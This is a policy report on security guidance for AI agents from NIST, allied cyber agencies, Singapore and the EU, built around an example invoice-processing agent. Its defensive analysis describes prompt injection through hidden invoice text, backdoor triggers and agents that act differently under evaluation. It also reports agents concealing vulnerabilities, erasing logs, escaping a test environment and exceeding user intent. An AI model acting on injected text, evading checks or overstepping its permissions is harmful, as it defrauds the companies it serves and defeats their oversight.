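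SP 800-218A, which NIST finished in July 2024, covers how to build models securely. It extends an earlier framework for secure software development to generative AI and powerful general-purpose models. NIST says it identifies the security-critical parts of a model and good practices for protecting them. It covers data, training, evaluation and the integration of a model into other software, but not deployment or operation. The company with the invoice agent probably buys its model, so it would use the document mainly to write questions for the supplier, such as who can alter the model's weights and how the supplier would detect a change. Even a perfectly protected model can still obey instructions written in white text in a PDF. NIST wants to map the document's practices to SP 800-53 controls in the overlay for developers.

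NIST's AI centre announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards for agents, lists it among the main US instruments in the field. Its three pillars are support for industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, open-source protocols that communities develop and maintain, and research into agent security and identity. Most of this is a programme for producing standards, so practitioners have nothing to implement yet. A company that builds agents might still want to take part, because protocols are much easier to change before they are widely adopted.

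### The identity project

NIST's most detailed work on agents concerns identity: how the accounting system can know which agent is calling, on whose behalf, and what it may do. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed that the NCCoE test how well existing standards answer this. They named five areas of interest:

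- identifying agents, so that access systems can tell them from people
- authorising agents, by granting rights and enforcing them at each request
- delegating access, by linking an agent to the user it acts for
- logging, by linking each action to the agent that took it
- tracking data flows, by recording where prompts and other inputs came from

The paper proposes testing six standards, which would do different jobs for the invoice agent. SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across systems, creates the agent's account when the company sets up the agent and deletes it when the company retires the agent. Each time the agent's software starts, a system called SPIRE inspects the running process and issues it a cryptographic identity in the SPIFFE format. OpenID Connect confirms the finance employee's identity when they log in. OAuth then supplies the access token that the agent shows to the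 accounting system. The agent finds and calls the accounting tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to outside tools and relies on OAuth for permissions.

The sixth standard, Next Generation Access Control, decides whether to allow the request. It holds users, resources and policies in a single graph and can change permissions in response to events. It could withdraw the agent's right to edit supplier records as soon as the agent opens an email from outside, much as the rule David C endorses would require. But the access system would need a signal that the email came from outside, and none of the six standards tracks where data came from once the model has read it. Since an injected request comes with valid credentials, tracking data flows is the area of interest most directly relevant to prompt injection, and it is also the one with the least existing technology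 to test.

Booth and colleagues ask reviewers some of the hardest questions, including how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict at deployment what it will need to do. They also ask how to tie an agent's actions to a human approval so that neither party can later deny it, and how to limit the damage after an injection succeeds. These questions complement the broader request for information that NIST issued in January.

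NIST narrowed the scope of its first project to make the work manageable. The project would cover agents inside an enterprise that controls both the agents and the systems they reach. The proposed use cases are office work, security operations and software development. NIST has left agents from untrusted outside sources for later, so the project would not cover a supplier's agent that negotiates discounts with the enterprise's invoice agent.

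The project would eventually produce an NCCoE practice guide, but that is still some way off. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). By mid-November, the centre had published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and was taking further comments on a rolling basis (NCCoE, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). It had not yet published a draft project description. An architect can already use the concept paper to choose standards or to question a vendor about them, but cannot get a tested configuration from it.

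### Old mistakes with credentials

While the project takes shape, NIST has been giving advice in blog posts. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo's August 2026 post, *Back to the Future*, argues that companies deploying agents are repeating mistakes that identity specialists spent decades correcting. It draws on the public comments and describes five such mistakes.

People often give an agent their own password because that is the easiest way to get it working. Fisher and Galluzzo, like the OpenID Foundation, want each agent to have its own credentials instead, bound to the person or system that operates it. They admit this is harder with consumers. A shop has little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself, and methods for binding an agent's login to a customer's are at an early stage.

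Another shortcut is to give the agent a long-lived key for each service it uses. Anyone who holds such a key can use it, and copies tend to end up in configuration files and logs. With a protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, the agent signs each request with a private key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. NIST (2026) issued its final guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse on 15 September. They were still a draft, IR 8587, when the August post appeared. Protecting tokens does not stop prompt injection, though, because a misled agent signs the fraudulent request with its own key.

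Even modern tokens can grant overly broad permissions. An ordinary OAuth token might carry a permission as coarse as "payments". The Rich Authorization Requests extension lets the agent request a much narrower permission, such as preparing one payment of £4,180 to a named supplier. Whoever grants the request has to check those details against the contract, because otherwise even a narrow permission could contain the attacker's account number. The post also mentions Transaction Tokens, a proposed way to carry the original authorisation along a chain of services and narrow it at each step, and AuthZEN, a common interface between policy decision points and the components that consult them, which would let the company replace its policy software without rewriting every tool.

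Developers like to run agents on their own machines, under their own accounts. These agents can access whatever the developer can, and the log records their commands as the developer's. Fisher and Galluzzo expect developers to keep running agents locally, so they recommend a hardened harness or a tightly controlled container. They note that the security community has not yet agreed on a standard way to deploy agents.

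The last warning is about approval fatigue, which attackers already exploit by sending login prompts until somebody presses "allow". MCP also has a feature called elicitation, which lets a server ask the user for more information in the middle of a task. A server can use it to clarify an ambiguous invoice, but also to get the employee's password, and the protocol warns against using it for sensitive information. One remedy under development is a "flight plan", a set of actions that the user approves in advance. NIST has no standard that covers approval fatigue, elicitation or flight plans.

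The August post ended with a promise of principles for durable agent design. The second post in the series, Booth and colleagues' *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), followed on 27 October. Such posts show practitioners where NIST is heading, but they carry less weight than a control or a guideline, and an auditor could not reasonably fail a company for not following them.

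### Whether existing standards will stretch

Fisher and Galluzzo are confident that today's identity standards are the right foundation for agents. Otsuka and colleagues disagree. They reviewed about 80 sources and concluded in April 2026 that agents need newly designed identity systems, because those built for people will keep failing. They rated SPIFFE and the related WIMSE standards as ready for use, but only for proving identity, and OAuth and MCP as partial solutions. They judged that the NCCoE's concept paper pointed in a sound direction but gave no implementation guidance, which was still a fair description in November.

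Some of Otsuka and colleagues' reasons are weaker than others. They point out that a model can respond differently to identical inputs, so a credential that proves an agent's identity cannot guarantee its behavior. Staff badges have the same limitation, which companies handle by restricting what each badge opens and reviewing what its holder did. Companies can do the same with agents. Otsuka and colleagues also worry that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies of it, but SPIFFE can already tell the copies apart because it identifies each running process.

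Their case is much stronger on chains of agents. OAuth works well when one person delegates to one agent. If that agent calls a second, which calls a third at another company, no widely deployed standard lets the last system verify the whole chain and confirm that each step narrowed the permissions. Transaction Tokens might do part of this. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme when the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains OAuth, met in San Francisco in November. Two working groups discussed it, and a separate exploratory session covered tracing delegation. Flanagan adds that much of the discussion was about problems the standards community had worked on for decades. This supports NIST's view of where the difficulties come from, but also suggests they may not be resolved soon.

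A reader commenting on the August post raised another difficulty. After a system grants permission, the agent may switch tools, find new data or take another route to its goal. Each step can be valid even though nobody authorised the combined result. For example, the invoice agent is allowed to look up contracts and to email suppliers about discrepancies. It could use those permissions to look up one supplier's prices and email them to a competitor, leaking a trade secret. The company would need a rule that takes account of the agent's earlier actions or tracks where the data came from, because better identities would not stop the leak.

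For a single internal agent, a company can use existing standards to establish who is calling and limit what the agent can reach, so waiting for a new design would be a mistake. A company whose agents will deal with other companies' agents will probably have to rebuild those controls. The NCCoE project will not settle the wider disagreement between NIST and Otsuka and colleagues, because it excludes outside agents, the subject on which they differ most.

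### How long zero trust took

NIST has taken one security architecture, zero trust, from an abstract model to working examples, and that history gives some idea of how long the same might take for agents. A zero trust system checks each request for access and does not trust a device more for being inside the company's network. NIST published a first draft of SP 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture*, in September 2019 and the final version in August 2020.

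The document gave practitioners a common vocabulary for the parts of the architecture. It divided the policy decision point into a policy engine, which decides whether to grant access, and a policy administrator, which signals the enforcement point to open or close the connection. It also described the information the engine should use, such as the state of the user's device, and several ways to arrange the parts. An architect could use the document to find places where a network let requests through unchecked, but it did not give settings for any product.

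The NCCoE supplied those later. It finalised its project description in October 2020, worked with 24 technology companies, and began releasing preliminary drafts of a practice guide in 2022. The final guide, SP 1800-35, came out in June 2025, nearly five years after the abstract model. It documents 19 example implementations built from commercial products, with configuration details and test results. An engineer can find an example that resembles their own network and copy much of it.

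In January 2022, the White House budget office told federal agencies to meet a set of zero trust goals by the end of September 2024, about nine months before the final guide appeared. The agencies worked from the abstract model, the NCCoE's drafts and guidance from CISA. Companies deploying agents today have less to work from, since NIST has not published even an abstract model for agents, and the NCCoE has not yet published a project description.

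NIST's work on agents could go faster because much of the zero trust architecture carries over, and Booth and colleagues plan to apply SP 800-207 to agents and publish results in instalments. SP 800-207 already noted that nobody had settled how AI and other software agents should authenticate themselves when they help to manage a network, and warned that an attacker might turn such an agent into a confused deputy.

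To turn SP 800-207 into a reference architecture for agents, NIST would have to make at least two additions. The policy engine would need data on which agent is making the request, for whom, for what task, and whether untrusted text influenced the request. Existing identity standards could supply the first three, but not the last. NIST would also have to add enforcement points that ordinary networks lack, in front of each tool, where the agent writes to its memory, and between agents. In the invoice agent, a check at the accounting system alone would miss the false note that the agent saves for next month.

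### The gaps

In the table below, "specified" means that NIST has finished a document practitioners can apply, "drafted" means that it has published a draft for comment, and "absent" means that it has published neither for agents, although general guidance may still help. The finished documents mostly cover what agents share with other software. Features specific to agents, such as memory and tracking untrusted text, are largely absent, so companies have to design them from research papers and vendors' advice. The table omits monitoring and incident reporting, which NIST covers separately in AI 800-4 and its October 2026 incident practices.

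| Part of an agent architecture | Closest NIST work | State |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the underlying computer systems | SP 800-53 and its baselines | Specified |
| Secure development of the model | SP 800-218A | Specified |
| Protection of access tokens | IR 8587 | Specified |
| Policy decision and enforcement points | SP 800-207 and SP 1800-35 | Specified for networks in general, absent for an agent's tool calls |
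| Names for attacks on agents | SP 2400-102 | Drafted |
| Priorities for managers | Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Drafted |
| Agent identity and delegation | Concept paper and two blog posts | Standards proposed, design absent |
| Choice of controls for agents | IR 8605D, planned as the last overlay volume | Absent |
| Tracking of untrusted data | An area of interest in the concept paper | Absent |
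| Harness and sandbox | General isolation controls, and advice in the August post | Absent |
| Vetting of tools | General supply chain controls | Absent |
| Agent memory | No design guidance | Absent |
| Human approval | A warning about consent fatigue in the August post | Absent |
| Stopping an agent and undoing its actions | General controls for incident response and recovery | Absent |

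## What national cyber security agencies recommend

Other security agencies have already advised on several subjects that NIST has yet to cover for agents, including how to vet tools and when a person should approve an action. The most detailed text is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published on 1 May 2026. It contains more than a hundred recommendations, so a company might reasonably try to use it as a checklist.

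### Five families of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five categories. Privilege risks come from excessive or stolen permissions. In one example, a procurement agent's compromised tool let an attacker approve payments. Behaviour risks include specification gaming, misread instructions and deception, such as an agent concealing a vulnerability it has found.

Design and configuration risks come from careless setup. In the agencies' scenario, a company adds a third-party scheduling component to an agent that sorts customer support tickets. The company grants broad access at start-up without thoroughly reviewing the component's privileges. An attacker then compromises the component. The agent still relies on stored permission decisions, so it can call account-management functions that should require a fresh check each time. The agent is also poorly isolated from other agents, so the attacker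 moves on to those that handle billing and refunds.

Structural risks come from the connections between a system's parts. The agencies imagine planning, retrieval and execution agents that keep handing each other an ambiguous task until the system runs short of resources. Parts of the system fail, some agents invent results, and others accept them as true. One agent then picks a malicious tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system.

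Accountability risks arise when nobody can tell why a system acted as it did. If several agents jointly approve an incorrect payment, the logs may be too fragmented to show which agent made the mistake. The company that split its invoice agent into four could face this problem even without an attack.

The families overlap, since the support-ticket attack depends on excessive privileges as much as on poor configuration. The recommendations are also harder to apply because the agencies arrange them by stage of work and do not link them to the risks. To prevent the support-ticket attack, a company would have to look under development for advice on vetting components, under deployment for separating agents, and under operation for checking every request. NIST's overlay outline is easier to use in this respect because each entry lists the attacks that the control addresses.

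### Recommendations for each stage

| Stage | Main readers | Recommendations | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | 14 | Trust in data sources, human oversight, identity, overlapping defences |
| Development | Developers and vendors | 34 | Testing, input filters, rollback, logging, third-party components |
| Deployment | Vendors and operators | 23 | Threat modelling, governance, gradual roll-out, safe defaults, isolation |
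| Operation | Vendors and operators | 37 | Monitoring, checks on outputs, human approval, privileges |

The company with the invoice agent is an operator, and also a developer if it built its own harness. If it bought the agent, it can use the first two groups as questions for the supplier.

For the design stage, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and keeping a registry of authorised agents. They also want people to be able to watch the agent, interrupt it, approve certain decisions and reverse its work.

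The development advice covers tasks that fall to different organisations. Only a company that trains models can use reward modelling to discourage specification gaming. A company that only assembles an agent can still test it. The agencies suggest varying the test conditions, such as the agent's degree of autonomy and whether other agents are present, because some agents behave differently under evaluation. The company can also keep earlier versions of the agent and return to one if needed. This restores the agent's behaviour but does not repair the supplier record that the agent altered, and the agencies offer much less advice on repairing such changes.

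The agencies recommend that a company expand the agent's access in phases at deployment and set it to stop and ask a person when it is uncertain. They also recommend "graceful degradation", which lets an agent keep partly working when some functions fail. The two defaults can conflict. If the contract database goes down, the invoice agent could safely keep sorting email but should not keep preparing payments, so the company has to decide in advance which failures stop which activities.

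The agencies give the most advice on operating agents. They recommend that operators monitor tool calls, memory and reasoning as well as final outputs, and regularly test whether the agent can get round its safeguards. They also recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, which alone would have stopped the patching agent from erasing the firewall logs for the insider.

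Some recommendations would add less protection than they appear to. The agencies suggest that several agents approve moderately risky actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. They also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy and having redundant agents check each other's outputs. But they do not ask for these agents to run on different models or read different sources, so the same problem could make them all fail.

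Appendix A lists 18 prerequisites, ten for design and eight for development. Most are ordinary security practices that a company should have in place before it adds an agent, such as supply chain checks, a tested incident response plan, and credentials that expire when the job is complete. Others are too loose to enforce. One recommends using frameworks "such as zero trust, the Application Security Verification Standard or OAuth2", which are an architecture, a list of security requirements and a protocol for granting access. A company could use only OAuth2 and say it had complied. Another allows only components that their owner fully understands, which would exclude the language model if taken literally.

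### Whether an auditor could use it

A checklist item is verifiable as written if two competent auditors with the same access would reach the same answer without inventing a threshold or test. The table applies this standard to twelve of the agencies' recommendations, in shortened form. In mutual TLS (fifth row), both ends of a connection prove their identity with certificates.

| Recommendation | Verifiable as written? | How to check it, or what is missing |
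|---|---|---|
| Deny any agent or key missing from the registry | Yes | Present an unregistered key and confirm the refusal |
| Give agents no write access to logs | Yes | Attempt to write from the agent's account |
| Stop agents from changing their own privileges | Yes | Attempt the change and inspect the permissions |
| Hold requests to delete logs until a person approves | Yes | Submit a request and confirm that it waits |
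| Use mutual TLS for all calls between agents and to services | Yes | Try to connect without a valid certificate |
| Compare the registry periodically with the agents running | Partly | An interval |
| Allow only listed tools and versions, regularly verified as secure | Partly | An interval, and a test for "secure" |
| Require human approval for high-impact actions | Partly | A list of those actions |
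| Conduct red teaming | Partly | A scope and a pass mark |
| Implement robust input validation | No | A set of attacks and a maximum success rate |
| Limit privileges to the minimum the task requires | No | A written definition of the task and the access it needs |
| Monitor for goal drift | No | A measure of drift and a level that triggers an alert |

The sample is hand-picked, so its proportions can't be generalized to the whole guide. Each item that passes describes a specific event that must or must not happen, and ordinary software can enforce that requirement. Most of the items that fail concern how well something works.

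A company could satisfy all five verifiable items and still send a payment to a thief. Its invoice agent could be in the registry, have a valid certificate, and never touch the logs or its own privileges, yet ask to change a supplier's bank details because it followed instructions in a fraudulent email. The vaguer recommendations are therefore too important to leave out, but someone has to make them precise.

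To test input validation, the company might run 200 different invoices with hidden instructions through the complete agent after every change of model. The agent would fail if any run produced a request to change a bank record. If none did, and the 200 were a random sample of the attacks the company expects, it could be 95% confident that the attacks' true success rate was below about 1.5%. The result would be weak evidence about attackers who adapt their wording to the agent. But an auditor could repeat the test, whereas a requirement for "robust" validation gives an auditor nothing specific to check.

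Even a verifiable item may not achieve its stated purpose. The agencies recommend mutual TLS "to ensure non-repudiation", so that neither side can later deny what it sent. Mutual TLS proves who is at each end while the connection is open, but it leaves no signed record of the messages. A company that needs proof of what was sent would have to sign each request, as the agencies recommend elsewhere for authorised commands.

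### Only low-risk tasks

In the guide's most restrictive sentence, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks." They base their caution mainly on how hard it is to test agents. Small changes in wording can alter evaluation results, and tests only partly reproduce real conditions. The agencies conclude that these gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". They add that security tools and standards for agents are immature, and that rules written to govern people do not always work for software that acts by itself.

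This advice does not match how organisations use agents today. The agencies themselves observe that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in critical infrastructure and defence. The OpenID Foundation describes insurers' agents that decide claims, which is not low-risk work either.

The agencies also do not define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive". Read strictly, the sentence would rule out the invoice agent, which handles bank details and confidential prices. Read more loosely, it would apply to each action separately. The agencies recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, so the agent might prepare payments while a person releases them. This addresses the risk but not the sensitivity of the data, because an agent that can only read contracts can still leak them.

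Later statements support both readings. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and expand autonomy as assurance matures. The conclusion of the joint guide also treats low-risk work as a starting point. Less than three weeks later, an agent booking gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by telling individuals to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), a national edition of the joint guide last modified on 10 September, keeps the original sentence for organisations.

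The Australian advice on harnesses is harder to reconcile with a strict limit. The Australian Signals Directorate's (2026) update on using harnesses in cyber defence encourages organisations of all sizes to use AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own software. One of its examples is Microsoft's MDASH, a harness that coordinates more than 100 specialised agents to find flaws and prove that attackers could exploit them. A list of unpatched flaws in Windows is sensitive in the ordinary sense. The directorate tells organisations to verify the results but does not explain how this work fits its rule about tasks.

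That update is about using agents for defence, so it doesn't list controls for the agents themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses* announces separate guidance on how the harness affects security, governance and operational risk, which is closer to what a company securing an agent needs.

Restricting agents to low-risk work is a sensible default for a company that has no evidence about its agent, but it is a poor audit criterion. The agencies' reasons for the restriction apply more strongly to a model's judgement than to fixed rules. A company that uses an agent for higher-risk work should therefore be able to show which fixed limits contain the damage if the model behaves as badly as it can.

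### The UK's interim advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six authors, put the restriction more gently when it summarised the joint guide in May. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes its advice to "Start small" and plan for failure. On 20 August, after several incidents in which AI systems took unsanctioned actions, the NCSC published more practical advice in a blog post. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that formal guidance will eventually replace the post.

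The NCSC asks organisations that plan to give an agent considerable autonomy to decide first how much it needs. A person can approve each action beforehand, monitor the agent and intervene, or not review its work at all. The NCSC does not forbid agents working without review, but it expects stronger controls as the possible harm grows, and human oversight for higher-risk uses.

Its account of sandboxes is more concrete than the joint guide's. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, describes two four-level scales, one for network access and one for isolating the computer that runs the agent. The isolation scale runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work to one with dedicated hardware. The levels for the network, as Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, lists them, are:

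1. unrestricted internet access
2. access only to approved destinations
3. access only to the service that runs the model
4. no external access, with the model inside the sandbox

An auditor can determine an agent's level by checking its network settings and attempting a few connections. The level does not show whether the restriction is sufficient, because the NCSC leaves each organisation to decide that based on its tolerance for risk. If the invoice agent uses an online accounting service, it cannot go above level 2. A company could set level 2 as its own requirement, and the auditor could then check whether the agent meets it.

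An approved list can still let a read-only agent leak data, though Heaton argues that it closes that route. If the list includes an email service, the agent can send confidential prices to anyone with an email address. The NCSC suggests proxies that understand the protocol or service in use and hold unusual communications for manual approval. For the invoice agent, a proxy could block email to any address not in the supplier register.

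Turner reports several other measures that the joint guide lacks or only touches on:

- A proxy can add credentials to the agent's requests, so the agent never holds them.
- Operators should repeat critical instructions during long tasks, because the harness may compress earlier text and lose them.
- First experiments should run in office hours, when people are available to intervene.
- Agents should identify themselves in outgoing traffic, so that outsiders can trace a problem to its source.

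The NCSC also insists that operators be able to "pull the plug" at once. Ending the agent's process may not be enough, so they should also be able to cut its network access and its connection to the model. An auditor could test this by starting a harmless task, triggering the shutdown and timing how long the agent keeps sending requests. The NCSC gives no maximum time, so the company would have to choose one.

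### Singapore's two documents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) treats agents as a management issue as well as a security one. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The framework covers limiting risks in advance, human accountability, technical controls and users' responsibilities. Version 1.5, last updated on 5 June, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies.

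IMDA distinguishes the actions an agent can take, which depend on its tools and permissions, from its freedom to choose among them, which depends on its instructions and on human involvement. An invoice agent that follows a detailed procedure has little freedom, but if its account can release payments, a successful prompt injection could still cause large financial losses.

IMDA differs most clearly from the joint guide on oversight. It considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow "impractical at scale", and recommends checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions and regular audits of whether the reviewers are still effective. Companies can guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, by tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how long they take to respond.

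These figures would help the company judge how carefully the finance employee reviews the 240 referrals received each year. If the employee approves every one within three seconds, the review is probably a formality. A low override rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a reliable agent would produce one too. The company could test the employee's reviews by adding a few false invoices to the queue and counting how many the employee catches.

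The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) covers the technical side. It is an addendum to the agency's 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems, and organisations should read the two together. The agency consulted on a draft in 2025 and published the final text on 17 June 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes the addendum's measures as voluntary. IMDA adapted its list of an agent's components partly from the draft, so its document and the addendum fit together fairly well.

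### European standards and law

The European standards body ETSI has published baseline security requirements for AI as EN 304 223. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to retirement. The standard applies to AI systems in general, but one requirement suits agents well: an AI system's permissions on other systems should be limited to what its function requires, and should be assessed for risk. According to CyberMaterial, the NCSC calls the standard a framework for best practice in its May guidance. Because it is a formal standard with numbered requirements, it is easier to cite in a contract than a blog post is, but an auditor still has to decide what a particular agent's function requires.

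The EU AI Act is the only text here that is law. It has no separate category for agents, which fall under its general definition of an AI system. The duties depend mostly on how the agent is used. The strictest duties relevant to agent security apply to "high-risk" systems, which generally include those that screen or rank job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or act as safety components in critical infrastructure. An invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk.

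Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must make them resistant to outsiders who try to alter their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. That wording is broad enough to cover prompt injection, although the Act does not name it. The systems must record events automatically, and the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it. Organisations that use such systems generally have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

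### Conflicts and legal force

The security agencies and IMDA agree on much of the basic design. They say an agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a company should widen the agent's autonomy gradually. People should approve the most dangerous actions, and logs should let investigators reconstruct events. No agency recommends relying on the model's own safeguards alone. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the documents were independent, because the NCSC helped write the joint guide and the agencies draw on many of the same sources. It is reassuring mainly because most of these measures come from long experience with other software.

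The main conflict is over whether companies may use agents for sensitive work. The joint guide, followed strictly, would rule this out, while the NCSC's August advice and IMDA's framework would allow it with stronger controls. A smaller conflict concerns supervision. The joint guide recommends real-time monitoring of agents' behaviour and decisions, which would be unrealistic if people had to do all of it, given IMDA's doubts about scaling human oversight. Companies could reconcile the two by having software monitor agents continuously and people review alerts and high-impact actions.

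| Document | Current version | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guide (Australian Signals Directorate and partners) | May 2026, Canadian edition modified in September | Voluntary |
| NCSC advice (Mascellino) | August 2026, interim | Voluntary |
| Agent framework (IMDA) | Version 1.5, updated June 2026 | Voluntary |
| Addendum on agents (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore) | Final, June 2026 | Voluntary |
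| ETSI EN 304 223 | Version 2.1.1 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| EU AI Act | As amended in July 2026 | Binding, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 |

Other European governments have also chosen advice over rules for now. NCSC Ireland (2026), for example, calls its guidelines on adopting AI securely "advisory rather than mandatory". A company that agrees in a contract to follow any of these documents should insist on a fixed version, because IMDA plans to keep updating its framework and the NCSC intends to replace its August advice.

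## What companies and researchers asked NIST to provide

Most official advice on agents is voluntary and unfinished, so companies still have time to influence it. NIST asked for their input in a January 2026 request for information. More than 930 organisations and individuals had replied by the 9 March deadline, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The replies are good evidence of what the AI industry wants from NIST, though not a reliable guide to which safeguards work.

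### The questions and who answered them

NIST sorted its questions into five groups: threats, security practices, ways to assess an agent, ways to restrict and monitor where it acts, and research and government help. It picked nine questions for respondents with little time, including how to assess a particular agent and how to undo its unwanted actions. Many respondents told NIST what to provide even though none of the nine came from the last group.

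Wallsten and Lam (2026) report over 80 substantive filings in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, an overview for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. They list about 70 filers, mostly technology companies and trade associations, along with JPMorgan Chase, several defence contractors, four university groups and California's privacy regulator. The list omits some serious filings, including those from the Future of Life Institute and the Center for a New American Security.

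Companies that sell agents or security products had much more reason to reply than a small manufacturer that uses an agent to process invoices. NIST also said it would publish every comment unredacted, which gave companies a reason to leave out embarrassing incidents. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, said the threats it described came from its own research and testing rather than from observed incidents.

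The filings are not independent, so counting them overstates how many people reached a view separately. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, a body that leading AI developers support, calls for combining fixed controls with "dynamic, reasoning-based defenses". TechNet (2026), a network of technology executives, uses the same phrase. TechNet also cites the same British testing tool and the same industry coalition's principles as CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications firms.

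The Frontier Model Forum calls prompt injection "currently unsolved", and Anthropic expects that no model will ever resist all hostile inputs. These statements deserve more weight because they go against the filers' commercial interests.

### Two readings of the replies

In May, NIST published its own analysis, AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). The analysis found wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new security threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help companies share information and promote standards.

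Respondents' agreement about new threats is less informative than their agreement about adapting old principles. NIST had asked them for threats "unique" to agents, but for existing practices it had asked both which were relevant and which might not fit.

Wallsten and Lam's reading is consistent with NIST's but more specific. They found that the most common position was to extend existing frameworks, and that filers ranked indirect prompt injection as the leading threat. They support each finding with examples of filers rather than a count, so "consensus" in their overview means a strong impression. Together, the requests they found most often and those in the filings themselves make a list of roughly six.

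| Request | Some of those asking | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An overlay or profile for agents | Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi | Companies already use NIST's general documents, which say little about agents |
| A fixed-rule layer outside the model | Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike | Training a model to refuse does not reliably stop attacks |
| Identities for agents | Okta, Twilio, OpenID Foundation | Other systems need to know which agent is calling, and to cut it off quickly |
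| Reference implementations and examples | American Bankers Association, Bank Policy Institute | Worked examples make integration and risk reviews easier |
| Standard evaluations | Google, Anthropic, Frontier Model Forum | Buyers cannot compare how secure agents are |
| Shared data on vulnerabilities and incidents | Lockheed Martin, AI Policy Network, Anthropic | Each company learns only from its own failures |

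BSA, a software trade association, raised a problem with the second request. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it told NIST that agents switch between tools in ways that make "static policy enforcement" difficult. It recommended that companies catalogue each agent's permissions and monitor its behaviour in real time. The catalogue would also help companies write the rules, because they need to know which tools an agent has before they can write rules for them.

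Anthropic asked for reusable test environments. It explained that each realistic test of an agent currently takes custom engineering, so companies rarely run one and cannot compare the results. Wallsten and Lam report that researchers at Princeton argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that are 99.9% to 99.999% reliable. An agent that handles 4,800 invoices a year would make about five mistakes a year at 99.9% reliability and about one every 20 years at 99.999%. To demonstrate 99.999% reliability with 95% confidence, testers would need about 300,000 runs without a mistake, which would be very difficult without shared, automated tests.

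The case for sharing data is strongest for threats that one company would struggle to find alone. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes backdoors that stay inactive until a phrase or an invisible code appears in the agent's input. Federal agencies process huge numbers of outside documents, any of which could carry the trigger. An agency that found a trigger could warn the others if it had somewhere to report it.

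### Extending old frameworks or writing new ones

The best argument for extending existing guidance is that a separate framework for agents could mean a second assessment of the same system. Federal agencies already have to assess most of their information systems against SP 800-53, including those that contractors run for them. Egan and Withers, of the Center for a New American Security, add that many of the underlying security questions are not new.

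Anthropic gave the most careful account of what extensions might miss. NIST's documents generally assume that harm comes from an attacker or from a person misusing the system. But an agent can cause harm without being attacked or exceeding its permissions. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and all emails from a certain person. The user means only that person's emails from last month, but the agent deletes both groups. In another, an agent without email access sends a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation.

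NIST's guide to incident response, SP 800-61, doesn't clearly cover these cases. It defines an incident partly by the absence of "lawful authority", but the user had given the agent authority over the calendar. All seven of the guide's examples begin with an attacker. Anthropic also found that the draft of NIST's generative AI profile listed misaligned goals as a risk, but the final version dropped the wording.

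*NIST RFI Response* (Mallah, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's filing, identifies two more gaps. Existing frameworks do not settle whose instructions prevail when the user, developer and platform disagree. They also assess components separately, so they can miss failures that arise only when several agents interact.

Neither Anthropic nor Mallah wanted NIST to discard its frameworks, and Mallah explicitly asked NIST to extend them, so the dispute is narrower than it appears. An overlay is a good way to explain how least privilege applies to an agent, but it cannot correct another document's definition of an incident.

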